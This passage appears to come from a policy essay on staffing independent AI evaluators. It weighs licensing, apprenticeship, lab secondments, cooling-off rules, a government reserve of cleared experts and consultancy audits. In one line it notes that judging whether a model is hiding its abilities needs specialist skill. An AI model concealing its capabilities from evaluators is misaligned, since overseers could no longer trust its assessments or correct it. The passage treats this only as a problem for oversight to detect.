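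Evaluators would keep an individual licence when they changed employers. An evaluator who could lose it for hiding a problem might be more willing to resist an employer who wanted a lenient report. But a licensing exam works best when a profession agrees on what its members should know, and AI evaluators do not yet agree. For now, a licence would be more useful as a record of honesty and past conflicts of interest than as proof of technical skill.

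Apprenticeship suits a field whose methods are still changing, because trainees can learn from work on real models. Its main fault is that it keeps the field within a small social circle. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some officials and AI executives saw existing safety groups as too close to the top AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended and that it takes no funding from frontier labs. The tie does not show that the investigation was biased, but if such ties are common, recruiting only through friends will preserve them. Trainees should work under at least two evaluators from different organisations, and those organisations should recruit some trainees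 from fields such as accident investigation and financial auditing.

The labs are the quickest source of technical skill. According to LawAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security. A lab could second some of them to an evaluating organisation for a fixed period while they keep their old jobs. Secondees should not assess their own employer, but having them assess a rival could expose trade secrets. Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese labs review one another's models carries the same risk.

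People who leave a lab permanently are safer recruits than secondees, because they have no job there to return to. Under AB 1405, Elena, the hypothetical evaluator who left her lab eight months ago, would have to wait four more months before auditing anything she had been responsible for there. She could audit other matters at once, provided she had no remaining interest, such as shares, that would impair her judgement. This rule is a sensible compromise, though 12 months may be too short if her old team still uses the system she built.

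Governments may need evaluators suddenly, for example after someone steals a model. LawAI found that even America's faster hiring methods routinely take three to six months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence can take more than a year. It proposes a national reserve of experts already vetted and cleared by the government, which could call them up for short periods. They would train together and have pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists.

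Such a reserve would save time in an emergency, but it would draw on the same people as the labs and evaluating organisations. If 30 of 60 experienced evaluators were reservists, calling them all up could halve the embedded teams when the labs most needed watching. Many candidates also own shares or options in AI companies, and the clearance requirement would exclude most foreign nationals. The government should count reservists as borrowed staff rather than new staff, and decide in advance who may not work on a crisis involving their own employer.

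Large consultancies can supply people faster than a nonprofit with 50 staff. Accenture and the defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients. Such firms are best suited to checking whether a company's stated controls work, which is the task in the White House accord. An experienced auditor doesn't need to be an AI researcher to confirm that every copy of the model weights had two approvals. Judging whether a model is hiding its abilities requires different skills, so the lab or regulator should ask who will do that work before relying on the firm's reputation.

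Apprenticeship is the best way to begin for the hardest work, followed by accreditation based on planted flaws once there are enough teams to test. If 60 people can lead an assessment at the end of 2026, and one in three of them trains one newcomer a year, the pool will grow to 80 by the end of 2027 and about 107 by the end of 2028, just before California's register becomes compulsory. This assumes that nobody leaves, that one year of training is enough, and that labs admit trainees alongside experienced evaluators, which they could start doing with the next team of six.
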